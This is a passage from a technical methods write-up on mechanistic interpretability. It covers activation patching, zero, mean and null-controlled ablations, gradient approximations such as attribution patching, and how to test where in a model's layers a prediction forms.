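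Patching clean into corrupted takes three runs. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the writes, runs the corrupted prompt, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one clean write put in. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, scores the result as the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

score = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "H" minus the logit of the first token of "Tokyo". If that difference is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 3.5 after the patch, the score is 7.5/10, or 0.75. A score can be below 0 or above 1.

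Patching a layer's clean output into the corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching its corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the clean output is necessary to keep the answer. An output can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates.

Suppose that layer 9 produces "Hanoi" only if layer 4 supplies "Vietnam" and layer 7 supplies "capital", and that the corrupted prompt changes both words. Corrupting the output of either layer 4 or layer 7 in the clean run breaks the answer, so both outputs are necessary. But neither is sufficient on its own, because restoring just one in the corrupted run leaves the other wrong, and layer 9 still doesn't produce "Hanoi".

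Suppose that layers 4 and 7 each produce "Hanoi" independently, and that layer 9 passes it on if either layer supplies it. Restoring either layer brings the answer back, so each is sufficient. Corrupting only one doesn't remove the answer, because the other still supplies it, so neither is necessary. An onset test that only removes layers would show no drop at layer 4 or layer 7, although both compute the answer.

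*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives a real example from tests on a Llama model. When all attention heads outside a comparison group were set to zero, the model kept about 70% of its accuracy, but zeroing only the comparison group reduced accuracy by less than 6%. The paper suggests that redundancy can produce such results, and so can removing other heads that were interfering.

Sufficiency also doesn't show that the patched layer computed the information itself. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a clean write at one layer is computed from the clean outputs of all the layers below it. Restoring layer 9 in either example would bring back "Hanoi", even though layer 9 only combines or passes on what it received. A failed patch is also hard to interpret. Zhao notes that the clean write may be incompatible with its corrupted surroundings, or the information may be spread over several places.

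### Direct, indirect and total effects

A layer can affect the prediction through the readout or by changing what later layers do. Let m be the measure in the clean run and w̃ the replacement for layer L's write. Each effect is then a drop in m:

- Total effect: m − m(write_L = w̃, later layers recomputed)
- Direct effect: m − m(write_L = w̃, later writes kept as they were)
- Indirect effect: m − m(write_L kept as it was, later writes taken from the ablated run)

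*The Hydra Effect* (2023) equates the total effect with the impact of an ablation. If m is a logit and normalisation is frozen, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, and the direct effect of zero ablation equals direct logit attribution, u_t·write_L / r_n. If m is a probability, the direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total because of the softmax.

Two toy networks show how the effects can differ. In network A, the residual stream is a single number, and its final value is the output. It starts at 1. Block 1 adds 3, which gives 4. Block 2 adds half its input, which gives 6. Block 3 subtracts a quarter of its input, which gives 4.5.

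Without block 1, the stream stays at 1, block 2 raises it to 1.5, and block 3 lowers it to 1.125. The drop is 3.375, more than the 3 that block 1 wrote, because block 2 amplified block 1's contribution and block 3 removed only part of the increase. Without block 2, the stream goes from 4 to 3, a drop of 1.5. This is less than the 2 that block 2 wrote because block 3 now subtracts 0.5 less. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair in real models. Without block 3, the output rises to 6, so the drop is −1.5.

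In network B, the stream has a hidden entry, which the readout gives no weight, and a visible entry, which is the output. Both start at 0. Block 1 writes 3 into the hidden entry, block 2 copies the hidden entry into the visible one, and block 3 increases the visible entry by a fifth, so the output is 3.6. Removing either block 1 or block 2 makes the output 0, because without block 1 the hidden entry stays at 0, and without block 2 the 3 never reaches the visible entry.

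| Network and block | Direct effect (gain in the readout) | Indirect effect | Total effect (zero-ablation drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, block 1 | 3 | 0.375 | 3.375 |
| A, block 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A, block 3 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| B, block 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B, block 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| B, block 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

In network A, the readout and ablation rank the blocks in the same order, and an onset estimate would pass Nguyen's proposed test. In network B, the readout puts the onset at block 2 and gives block 1 no credit, but removing block 1 does exactly as much damage as removing block 2. The estimate therefore fails the test, even though the answer becomes readable at block 2.

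The drops in network B add up to 7.8, more than twice the output, because blocks 1 and 2 form a chain and each block's drop includes the whole chain's contribution. Ablation drops are therefore not shares of the prediction, even when divided by their sum.

Network A also shows how much the measured effect depends on the replacement. Suppose that block 1 writes 3 on this input but 2 on average. Mean ablation then lowers the output to 3.375, a drop of 1.125, which is a third of the drop from zero ablation. If block 1 wrote 3 on every input, mean ablation would not change the output.

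The last layer has no indirect effect, because no layer comes after it. Skipping layer 16 in Nguyen's 16-layer model leaves h_15 as the final state, so the probability falls from f(h_16) to f(h_15). That difference is the share that IG-Lens gives layer 16. For "anoi", the share is 59 percentage points, so skipping layer 16 must lower the probability by 59 points, however the model computes the answer. If a test compares layer 16 with another layer, only the other layer's drop could be evidence against the estimate.

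### One layer's write or the whole state

Patching the state h_L, as in the Eiffel Tower example, changes the starting vector and all L writes at once. In network A, setting the state to zero after any of the three blocks reduces the output from 4.5 to zero. Because the drop is the same each time, it doesn't measure what each block contributed, which was also the problem with conductance.

Replacing the state at just one position in a transformer does not always have the full effect, because attention can bring the information back from other positions. For example, if the state at "is" in "The capital of Vietnam is" is replaced after layer 3 of a 16-layer model, thirteen layers remain that could bring back information from "Vietnam", compared with only one after layer 15. The damage would therefore tend to grow with depth, regardless of which layer computed the answer.

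State patching is still useful for tracing when information reaches a position, as in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

### One position or all of them

A layer runs at every token position, and an ablation can remove its output at one position or at all of them. If layer 6 retrieves "Hanoi" at the word "Vietnam" and attention later carries it to "is", skipping layer 6 only at "is" leaves the answer intact. Skipping it at every position removes the answer, but it also removes everything else layer 6 computes for the sentence, and that may be the reason for losing the answer.

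IG-Lens reads only the states at the position where the next token is predicted, so ablating the layer's output at that position alone is the closest match to its shares. Ablating all positions tests the broader claim that the prediction depends on the layer's output at any position in the text. For the last layer, both ablations give the same result because no later attention reads the other positions.

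Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used interventions that separate some of these cases. They measured how much disturbing an earlier layer s changes the write of a later layer l:

D(s, l) = ‖write_l − write_l after the intervention‖ / ‖write_l‖

Full ablation skipped layer s both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated the answer. Prefill-only ablation skipped it only while the model processed the prompt, so any later disturbance must come from the absence of layer s's output at the prompt's positions. In the Hanoi example, prefill-only ablation would remove layer 6's output on the question but not on the answer. Since the answer repeats the word "Vietnam" before "Hanoi", layer 6 could still look up the capital while the model generates the answer.

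Zhang and colleagues' third intervention tests whether layer l directly uses layer s's write. They subtracted write_s from layer l's input and recomputed only layer l, leaving the layers in between unchanged. They did this at all positions and then only at generated ones.

In network B, skipping block 1 removes the writes of both later blocks, but it can't show whether block 3 uses block 1's write directly. Subtracting block 1's write from block 2's input removes everything block 2 writes. The same subtraction at block 3's input changes nothing, because block 3 uses only the visible entry. Block 1 therefore affects block 3 only through block 2.

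On maths problems, all of these interventions tended to cause the largest disturbances when applied to the middle layers. This is evidence that later layers depend on the middle ones, but D(s, l) measures changes in writes, not in the prediction, and a later write could change a great deal in directions that barely affect the answer. Layers with large writes may also cause large disturbances just because those writes are large. A size-matched null would help to check this.

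### How much the choice changes the results

Changing only how the prompt is corrupted can change where a fact seems to be stored. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed this in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the prompt either by adding random noise to the landmark's tokens or by swapping in another landmark. They then restored the clean MLP outputs at the landmark's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

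The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when the corruption was noise, but that peak was barely noticeable when a different landmark was swapped in. The highest value was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap, across different numbers of restored layers. A researcher who had estimated an onset near layer 16 could have found strong support or almost none, depending on the corruption.

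Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. In a task like the one with Mary and John, an early attention head that helps the model seemed to hurt it under noise, and the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. They recommended swapping tokens but did not dismiss the results with noise.

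More recent comparisons found closer agreement between zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to remove sets of components that matter for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for sets of attention heads and MLPs, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of individual neurons. Some of the neuron sets in Llama models looked clearly less necessary under mean ablation, but the main conclusions held with both methods. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its score on a maths benchmark fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. That difference is smaller than the spread between random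 samples of the data.

However, these experiments removed several components at once, whereas an onset test usually removes one layer. Two methods can agree on the damage from removing a whole set and still disagree about which component in it matters most. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked individual components in GPT-2 small on factual recall, and the first layer's MLP ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping. But Zhang and Nanda note that this MLP strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task, so almost any method would find it. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the methods would also agree on the middle layers, where the choice of method could change an onset test's result.

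The ablation type can also change which attribution method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested several methods with both patching and zero ablation, and some gradient-based methods did well under patching but much worse under zero ablation. An onset estimate could likewise pass a patching test at layer 15 but fail a test that skips layers. Repeating the failed test with mean ablation would show whether losing the layers' constant output caused the failure.

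## How can an onset estimate be tested at low cost?

Nguyen's proposed test needs only the model, some text and a way to ablate one layer at a time. The weaker form, described earlier, compares ablating a token's onset layer with ablating a layer that has little credit. In the stronger form, Nguyen's onset estimate should identify the layer where ablation does the most damage, and do so more often than an onset measured in logits, particularly for tokens whose probability rises and falls with depth. As of August 2026, Nguyen's code repository had three commits and contained no ablation script or results for either form.

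The published Hanoi example isn't enough to run the test, because its shares for layer 12 are for the first twelve layers combined, and ablating layer 12 would remove only one of those layers.

The stronger form can also fail when the attribution is right. The onset is the layer where a running total crosses a threshold, and that layer need not have the largest share. With a threshold of 60%, the onset of "Vietnam" is layer 14, which adds 14 points, but layer 15 adds 19. If ablating layer 15 did more damage than ablating layer 14, the result would agree with the shares, but the onset estimate would still fail the test. The weaker form avoids this problem as long as the comparison layer has little credit.

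### A procedure for running the test

The steps below are a proposal that fills in what Nguyen left open.

1. Split the prompts into a pilot set and a held-out set. Keep each prompt whole, because tokens in the same sentence share most of their context.
2. Using only the pilot set, choose the kinds of token to test, the onset rule, the layers to compare, the replacement for an ablated write and the measure of damage. Also choose a margin, meaning how much more damage the onset layer has to do than the comparison layer. Write all of this down.
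3. Run the model normally on the held-out prompts and store the state after every layer. Apply the readout to each state and compute each token's onset.
4. For each token, ablate one layer's write at the position that predicts the token, rerun the layers above and record the damage. Repeat for every layer.
5. Compare the damage at the onset layer with the damage at the comparison layer, using the margin from step 2.

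The model predicts each token at the position before it, so the test for "H" ablates layers at "is". The text should stay the same in every run. If the model wrote a new answer after each ablation, it might begin with something other than "H", and the probability of "anoi" would then be little evidence about the layer.

Mean ablation is a reasonable default for step 4 because it keeps the part of the layer's output that is the same on every prompt. Repeating the test with zero ablation would show how much the result depends on that choice.

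*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) gives some reasons to fix and report these details. The study uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's states into many separate features, and measures how much the output changes when one feature is switched off. The token at which Noël measured the effect accounted for 67% of its variance, more than the choice of feature and the choice of autoencoder combined. That figure may not carry over to layers, but what a layer does also varies from token to token.

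Adjusting for the size of the disturbance can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained autoencoder with similarly rare features of a random one. The trained features had effects about a third smaller in raw terms, but about two-thirds larger per unit of disturbance. Step 4 should record both the damage and how far each ablation moves the residual stream, although a size-matched null is a better control than dividing the damage by that distance.

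Special tokens can also distort averages. The first position of a text usually holds a beginning-of-text marker, and the state there can be so large that it dominates any average that includes it. In one released autoencoder, including that position lowered a standard measure of fit from 0.863 to −3.5. The average write used for mean ablation should exclude such positions.

Noël's project also shows why the held-out set matters. Every explanation supported only by results on 96 text sequences failed on 384, even though those earlier results were statistically significant. Before running a later experiment, Noël wrote down the predictions and the decision rule, including what would count as failure.

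### What the test costs

For each prompt, a 16-layer model needs one clean pass and 16 ablated ones. About half of this work is unnecessary. Ablating layer L doesn't change any state below it, so a researcher can start from the stored state and rerun only the 16 − L layers above. Over all 16 ablations, that comes to

15 + 14 + … + 1 + 0 = 120 layer runs = 7.5 full passes.

The total, including the clean pass, is 8.5 passes instead of 17. For a model with n layers, the total is (n + 1)/2, so an 80-layer model needs 40.5 passes.

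Ablating only the predicting position takes much less compute. In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so changing the state at "is" can't affect any earlier word. The researcher can save what attention uses from the earlier positions (the same cache used in text generation) and rerun the upper layers at "is" alone. For a 100-token prompt, the clean pass runs 16 layers at 100 positions, or 1,600 single-position layer runs. The ablations for one token add 120 of these runs, or 7.5%.

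This count excludes the readouts. In a small model with a large vocabulary, a readout can take more computation than a layer at one position, and the test needs one readout for every layer's state and one for every ablation. The total computation also grows with the number of tokens, because each needs its own ablations. Ablating ten positions in a single run would save time, but the later tokens would also be affected by the ablations at earlier positions.

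The same ablated runs can test any number of onset rules, because the damage from skipping layer 9 doesn't depend on how the onset was calculated. Nguyen's comparison between probability onsets and logit onsets therefore requires no extra ablations. Reusing the runs also makes it easy to try twenty rules and report the best one, which is another reason to write down the choice of rule in advance.

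### Gradient approximations

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a way to estimate the effects of all possible patches at once. It uses the gradient of the measure m, which gives the rate at which m changes as an activation changes, and assumes that the rate stays constant all the way to the replacement w̃:

estimated change in m = (w̃ − write_L) · ∂m/∂write_L

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, to get the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass, to get the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda calculated that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would be about 30,000 times faster this way than running each patch separately.

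An onset test requires far fewer patches, so the approximation saves less compute. With 16 layers, it replaces about 8.5 passes with four, and it saves almost nothing if the test ablates only the predicting position.

The approximation also tends to be worse for large components. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of attention heads and bad for the residual stream. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared it with real patching in eight models, on 100 prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the outputs of MLPs, the correlation was 0.910 in Gemma2-2B, 0.471 in Qwen2-7B and 0.006 in GPT-2 Large, where the estimates gave almost no information about which MLPs mattered.

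Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways the estimate can miss an important component. One is saturation. Suppose an attention head gives "Vietnam" 99.9% of its attention, and a patch lowers the pre-softmax score for "Vietnam" by 10. The head's attention to "Vietnam" falls to about 4%, but the softmax curve is almost flat near 99.9%, so the gradient predicts a fall of less than one percentage point.

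The estimate can also fail when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If ablating a layer directly lowers m by 2.0 and indirectly raises it by 1.8 through later layers, the true drop is 0.2. An approximation that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives 1.98 instead of 1.8, so the estimated drop is 0.02, a tenth of the true drop.

The improved method, AtP\*, has a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention, it recalculates the attention exactly and uses gradients only after that step. To reduce cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Neither fix suits an onset test very well. The attention fix applies to patches of queries and keys, but a layer's write passes through many later attention heads that might be saturated. The cancellation fix needs an extra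 backward pass for each of the n layers, or (n + 1)/2 passes if computation is reused. Even with reuse, a 16-layer model needs about as much compute as 17 forward passes, twice what it takes to ablate every layer and get the exact answer.

RelP, a method from Jafari and colleagues, takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network under special rules for each kind of operation. It raised the correlation for MLPs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956, but the correlation for MLPs was only 0.622 in Qwen2-7B, the largest model that Jafari and colleagues tested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper that also uses RelP, found that RelP performed best among attribution methods on a standard interpretability benchmark.

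It isn't clear which part of the network causes most of the error in attribution patching. Nanda blamed normalisation for much of the error in the residual stream, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that removing normalisation from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate. Saturated attention may not explain the error either, at least for whole states. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a whole state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen.

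Kramár and colleagues suggest normal patching for whole layers. Gradient methods become useful once a layer has passed the test and you want to find which of its thousands of neurons matter. Even then, Kramár and colleagues and Nanda recommend checking the highest-scoring components with normal patching.

### How to measure the damage

Probability is the natural measure for IG-Lens, whose shares are in percentage points, but it depends heavily on how confident the model was to begin with. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and an ablation always lowers the target's lead over the other by 3 logits:

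| Lead before | Lead after | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.61 | 1.81 | 3 |
| −2 | −5 | 0.11 | 2.88 | 3 |

The same loss lowers the probability by 0.045 or by 0.61, depending on where it starts. Log-probability helps when the target starts out unlikely, but it understates damage to a confident prediction about as much as probability does. Only the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), change by the same amount in all three rows. With two tokens, the log-odds are the difference between the logits. With a full vocabulary, they compare the target with all the other tokens together.

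In the Hanoi example, "H" ends at a probability of 98.4%, or log-odds of 4.1, while "capital" ends at a probability that rounds to 100.0%, or log-odds of at least 7.6. Losing 5 in log-odds would lower the probability of "H" by 69 percentage points and that of "capital" by at most 7. Since "capital" also has the earlier onset, averaging probability drops could make early-onset tokens look less dependent on any layer simply because their final probabilities are higher.

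For a single token, probability, log-probability and log-odds rise and fall together, so they rank the layer ablations identically. They can disagree once the researcher averages over tokens, which any serious test has to do. It makes sense to report both log-odds and probability, because a fall in probability from one in a million to one in a billion is a large loss in log-odds, even though the model would almost never have produced the token anyway.

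Many patching studies use the logit difference between the right answer and one chosen alternative, such as the logit of "H" minus that of the first token of "Tokyo". This works well when the corrupted prompt supplies an obvious alternative. Kramár and colleagues warn that the result depends on the chosen alternative, which may not be meaningful if several continuations are plausible. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) addresses this by subtracting the average logit of all nine alternatives from the logit of the model's original answer.

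*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the right answer's logit relative to the change in the average logit over all four options. The right answer's logit alone is not a good measure, because adding 2 to every logit raises it without changing the probabilities, and because a component can also help the right answer by lowering the wrong answers' logits.

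### Comparisons that can't fail

Some ablations agree with the logit lens in any model. Skipping the last layer always lowers the probability by that layer's IG-Lens share. Skipping all the layers above L at the predicting position sends the state after layer L straight to the readout, so the model's output is the logit lens at L. Belrose and colleagues define the logit lens this way, as the model with every later write set to zero.

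Skipping layers 15 and 16 at "is" necessarily lowers the probability of "H" from 98.4% to about 0.3%, and skipping only layer 16 necessarily lowers it to about 70.7%. These drops only repeat the calculation that produced the onset, so they don't confirm that the prediction forms at layer 15. Replacing the skipped writes with a constant has the same problem, because the output then equals a logit lens with that constant added to the state.

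An onset test should leave out the last layer and ablate the others one at a time. Tokens such as "anoi", whose onset is layer 16, can't count as successes.

These comparisons are still a good check on the code. If skipping layer 16 doesn't lower "anoi" by 59 points, within rounding, the readout and the ablation are probably using different vectors. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found this mistake easy to make. In GPT-NeoX models, the standard list of hidden states contains the residual stream before each layer, except for the last entry, which is taken after the final normalisation. In Mamba, which isn't a transformer, each block returns its output and the running stream separately, so storing only the stream gives the state from one block too early. That state differed from the right one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

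Nguyen's script takes its states from the same kind of list, and its instructions assume that applying the readout to the last entry gives the model's true probability. If that entry is already normalised, the readout normalises it a second time, and the last layer's share may be wrong. One line of code can check for this by comparing the result with the model's actual output. Jiang solves the problem by capturing the residual stream directly after each layer and, when intervening, setting the layer's output so that this same stream takes the intended value.

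### Comparing tokens within a layer

Comparing two layers on the same token can mislead because ablating some layers, such as the first MLP in GPT-2, does more damage than ablating others, whatever the token is. An onset rule that often picks such a layer will tend to pass, and a rule that picks layers that do less damage will tend to fail, even if both rules are equally good at telling tokens apart.

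A better comparison keeps the layer fixed and varies the token. The statistic proposed here does this by ablating layer L and taking the difference

d_L = (average damage to tokens whose onset is L) − (average damage to all other tokens).

Averaging d_L over the tested layers gives one number. It should be above zero if tokens depend more than usual on their own onset layer. Here is an invented example, with damage in log-odds:

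| | Ablate layer 12 | Ablate layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with onset 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Tokens with onset 15 | 4 | 3 |

Nguyen's comparison gives a mixed result because ablating layer 12 causes a larger loss for all tokens than ablating layer 15. Tokens with onset 12 therefore pass, and tokens with onset 15 fail. Within each layer, however, the tokens whose onset is there lose 1 more than the others, so d_L is 1 at both layers and the onset estimate reflects a real difference between tokens.

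Suppose that all tokens lose 4.5 at layer 12 and 2.5 at layer 15, regardless of onset. Tokens with onset 12 would still pass Nguyen's comparison, although their onsets carry no information about the damage. In this case d_L is zero at both layers.

Some tokens may also be easier to disturb than others at every layer. If these tokens tend to have late onsets, d_L will be too high at late layers and too low at early ones, and the two errors may not cancel. Subtracting each token's average damage across the tested layers before computing d_L removes this difference between tokens. The researcher can estimate how large the average d_L could get by chance by shuffling the onsets among the tokens many times and recomputing the average each time.

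The comparison needs enough tokens at each layer. Most predictions settle near the last layers, so a random sample of text may contain very few tokens with an onset at layer 6. Setting a minimum number per layer in advance would be sensible. Tokens with the same onset may also share another property. "Capital", "of" and "Vietnam" all have early onsets and all repeat words from the question, so a layer that helps with copying could produce a positive d_L even if the exact onset were uninformative. Comparing repeated words only with other repeated words would help to separate the two explanations.

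Correlating each layer's share with its damage across tokens would use more of the attribution than a single onset does, but it would be sensitive to noise because many shares are close to zero. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a lower correlation between input tokens' attribution scores and ablation effects when the sample included every token, probably because most scores were so small that noise had more influence. Layer 13's shares for "The", "H" and "of" are all within 0.3 points of zero, so the ranking of those three tokens by share would mostly reflect noise.

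## Which controls separate a layer's computation from the damage any disturbance would do?

Ablating a layer can damage a prediction because the model loses something the layer computed, or just because the ablation changes the residual stream at a depth where almost any change does harm. An ablation profile, which plots the damage from ablating each layer against depth, does not distinguish these causes. An onset estimate can therefore pass Nguyen's test just because it picks a layer that is sensitive to almost any change.

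Comparing tokens within a layer, as d_L does, cancels any fragility that affects all tokens alike, but it can't show whether the damage to a particular prediction comes from what the layer wrote. To test that, a researcher has to compare the ablation with a second disturbance.

### Fragile depths

The first layers are the clearest case of fragility. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of zeroing one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen could no longer write coherent text without layer 1, and neither could Llama without its first two layers.

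Comparing tasks helps to separate this general fragility from a task-specific effect. Removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layers 15 or 18 in Llama, cut accuracy on maths problems by 60–80%. On trivia questions, the largest drops from removing a single middle layer in either model were 10–30%. Qwen also stayed largely fluent without layer 23. If removing these layers simply disrupted the model in general, we would expect them to stand out on trivia too. However, a maths solution takes many steps and one slip can ruin it, so the same disruption may lower accuracy more on maths than on trivia, where answers are short.

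The apparent importance of late layers depends on which tokens the researcher measures. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn on ten maths problems and recorded the largest change in the output probabilities. When they included the token being predicted at each position, the late layers mattered about as much as the earlier ones. When they skipped each layer only up to a certain point in the text and measured only the predictions after it, the second half of the layers had very little effect, apart from a few at the very top.

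Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers mostly refine the current prediction and compute little that later tokens reuse. They found the same pattern in the 8B and 405B Llama models and a weaker version in Qwen 3. This is a reason for an onset test to ablate at "is" and measure the damage to "H". Averaging the damage over the rest of a long answer would make early layers look more important, because a late layer can be essential to every token it helps predict and still contribute almost nothing to the tokens after it.

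Skipping a late layer is also usually a smaller disturbance. In the same 70B model, the size of each layer's write relative to the residual stream falls sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. Part of any ablation profile may therefore reflect how much each layer writes. How far a state moves isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) compared how far a disturbance to the input moves each layer's state with how well restoring the clean state at that layer recovers the output. The two measures were strongly anti-correlated in both models that passed a check on patching quality.

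### Damage at the first token

Position in the text matters as well as depth. Noël's results showed that the very large state at the first position can distort an average. That state can also account for most of the damage from an ablation.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question shifts its answer to another question about the same thing. The shift depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. Armstrong removed that direction across a band of layers by setting each state's component along it to an average value.

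In Gemma-2-27B, applying the ablation at every position raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to 15.4 times its normal level. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by 23 points. When Armstrong spared the first token, perplexity rose by only 10% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The shift between answers disappeared in both cases. In 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, sparing the first token kept the rise in perplexity to 1.3% or less.

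Many models direct most of their attention to the first token, so damage there plausibly spreads to every later position. Most of the damage behind the 15-fold rise came from this one position, so the rise alone doesn't show that Gemma needs this direction to predict ordinary text. Sparing every position with an unusually large state worked less well, and perplexity still rose to 2.6 times its normal level. An onset test that ablates only the predicting position avoids the problem. A test that ablates all positions should either spare the first token or report the damage both with that token ablated and with it spared.

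As a control, Armstrong also removed a random direction, which left 75–106% of the shift intact. This control is weaker than it looks because, on ordinary text, removing the chosen direction moves a typical state about eight times as far as removing a random one. The variance of Gemma's states along the chosen direction is about 63 times the average for a direction, compared with 0.9 times for a random one. A fair comparison needs a disturbance of the same size.

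### Size-matched nulls

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) makes such a comparison for MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. These models combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence through a running state. Kousar and Zia ablated one block at a time and measured accuracy on 50,000 images.

If a block normally writes x and its average write is x̄, mean ablation adds the disturbance

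Δ = x̄ − x

to the residual stream. The shuffled null adds the same numbers in a different order, and the sign-flip null keeps their order but reverses the signs of a random half or so. For example:

- Real disturbance: (3, −1, 0, 2)
- Shuffled: (0, 3, 2, −1)
- Signs flipped: (3, 1, 0, −2)

All three vectors have length √14 and enter at the same place, but only the first removes what the block computed. Kousar and Zia kept each shuffle the same for all images and positions and averaged the results over ten shuffles per block. The sign-flip null is a weaker comparison because about half of its entries match the real disturbance, but it has the advantage of never moving a large value into a channel that normally holds small ones.

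The content effect of block b, in percentage points, is

C_b = 100 · E_i[correct_null(i) − correct_real(i)]

where E_i is an average over images, and each "correct" is 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under that disturbance and 0 if it doesn't. A positive C_b means that the real ablation does more harm than its null.

In MambaVision-T, the smallest model, ablating block L2B4 caused a drop of 1.13 points, the largest for any of the 12 blocks. Disturbances that carry none of the block's content did at least as much damage. The shuffled null caused a drop of 1.29 points, so C_b is −0.16, and the sign-flip null caused a drop of 1.35. The ablation result alone therefore doesn't show that L2B4's computation is the most important. The model appears to be sensitive to disturbance at this position, and L2B4 also receives the largest disturbance relative to the residual stream.

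Pooled over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016. This interval lies well within the ±0.10 margin that Kousar and Zia set after a pilot but before the main runs.

A null that always matched the real ablation would be useless, so they ran the same test on two attention-only image classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. All columns except the last are in percentage points of accuracy:

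| Model | Average damage per block | Pooled content effect | Block where real ablation is worst relative to its null | Block where the null is worst relative to real ablation | Content share, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.02 | +0.19 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.07 | +1.01 | −1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.11 | +4.22 | −8.75 | 0.91 |

In DeiT-Small's second layer, the real ablation caused a drop of 9.7 points and the null a drop of 5.4, so the test can detect content. Pooling the layers hides this almost completely because positive and negative effects cancel. DeiT-Small's pooled effect is about a tenth of a point, although its individual layers range from +4.22 to −8.75. The pooled interval for MambaVision therefore means little without the results for each block.

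There is also an objection to comparing these models in percentage points. A block whose ablation costs 0.1 points can hardly do 1 point more damage than its null. MambaVision's blocks do so little damage that their content effects would look small in any case. Kousar and Zia dealt with this by scaling the effects:

R = √(Σ C_b² / Σ d_b²)

Here d_b is the damage from the real ablation, and an estimate of sampling noise is subtracted from each C_b². By this measure, MambaVision-T is close to Swin-T, and the two larger MambaVision models score 0.42 and 0.25. The results still support the claim that removing any one block of MambaVision does little damage, most of which a disturbance of the same size would also do, but they don't show that its blocks carry unusually little content.

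R also has a weakness, because squaring C_b counts a null that does more damage than the real ablation as content. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4. The gap probably reflects large values landing in the wrong channels more than anything the layer computes. Leaving this layer out lowers DeiT-Small's R from 0.91 to about 0.46.

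A single shuffle can also mislead. Swin-T's first block had a content effect of +1.65 with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten.

Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together caused a drop of 20.6 points, while the drops from ablating each block separately add up to only 3.0. Across the three model sizes and both block types, removing all blocks of one type caused a drop 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single-block drops.

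Some of that extra damage could arise because disturbances from different blocks point in similar directions and add up. To allow for this, Kousar and Zia applied one shared shuffle to all blocks in a stage, which kept the disturbances aligned. Together, these nulls did only 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects. The blocks' content therefore matters a good deal when a whole group is missing, even though it has little measurable effect when one block is ablated, probably because the remaining blocks compensate.

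### What carries over to language models

The method applies directly to language models, because they also add each layer's write to a residual stream. For "H", a researcher would subtract layer 15's actual write at "is" from its average write, shuffle the entries of the difference, add the result at the same place and rerun layer 16. The added compute is modest. For a 100-token prompt and a 16-layer model, ten shuffles per layer add 1,200 single-position layer runs to the 1,720 that the test already needs, not counting readouts.

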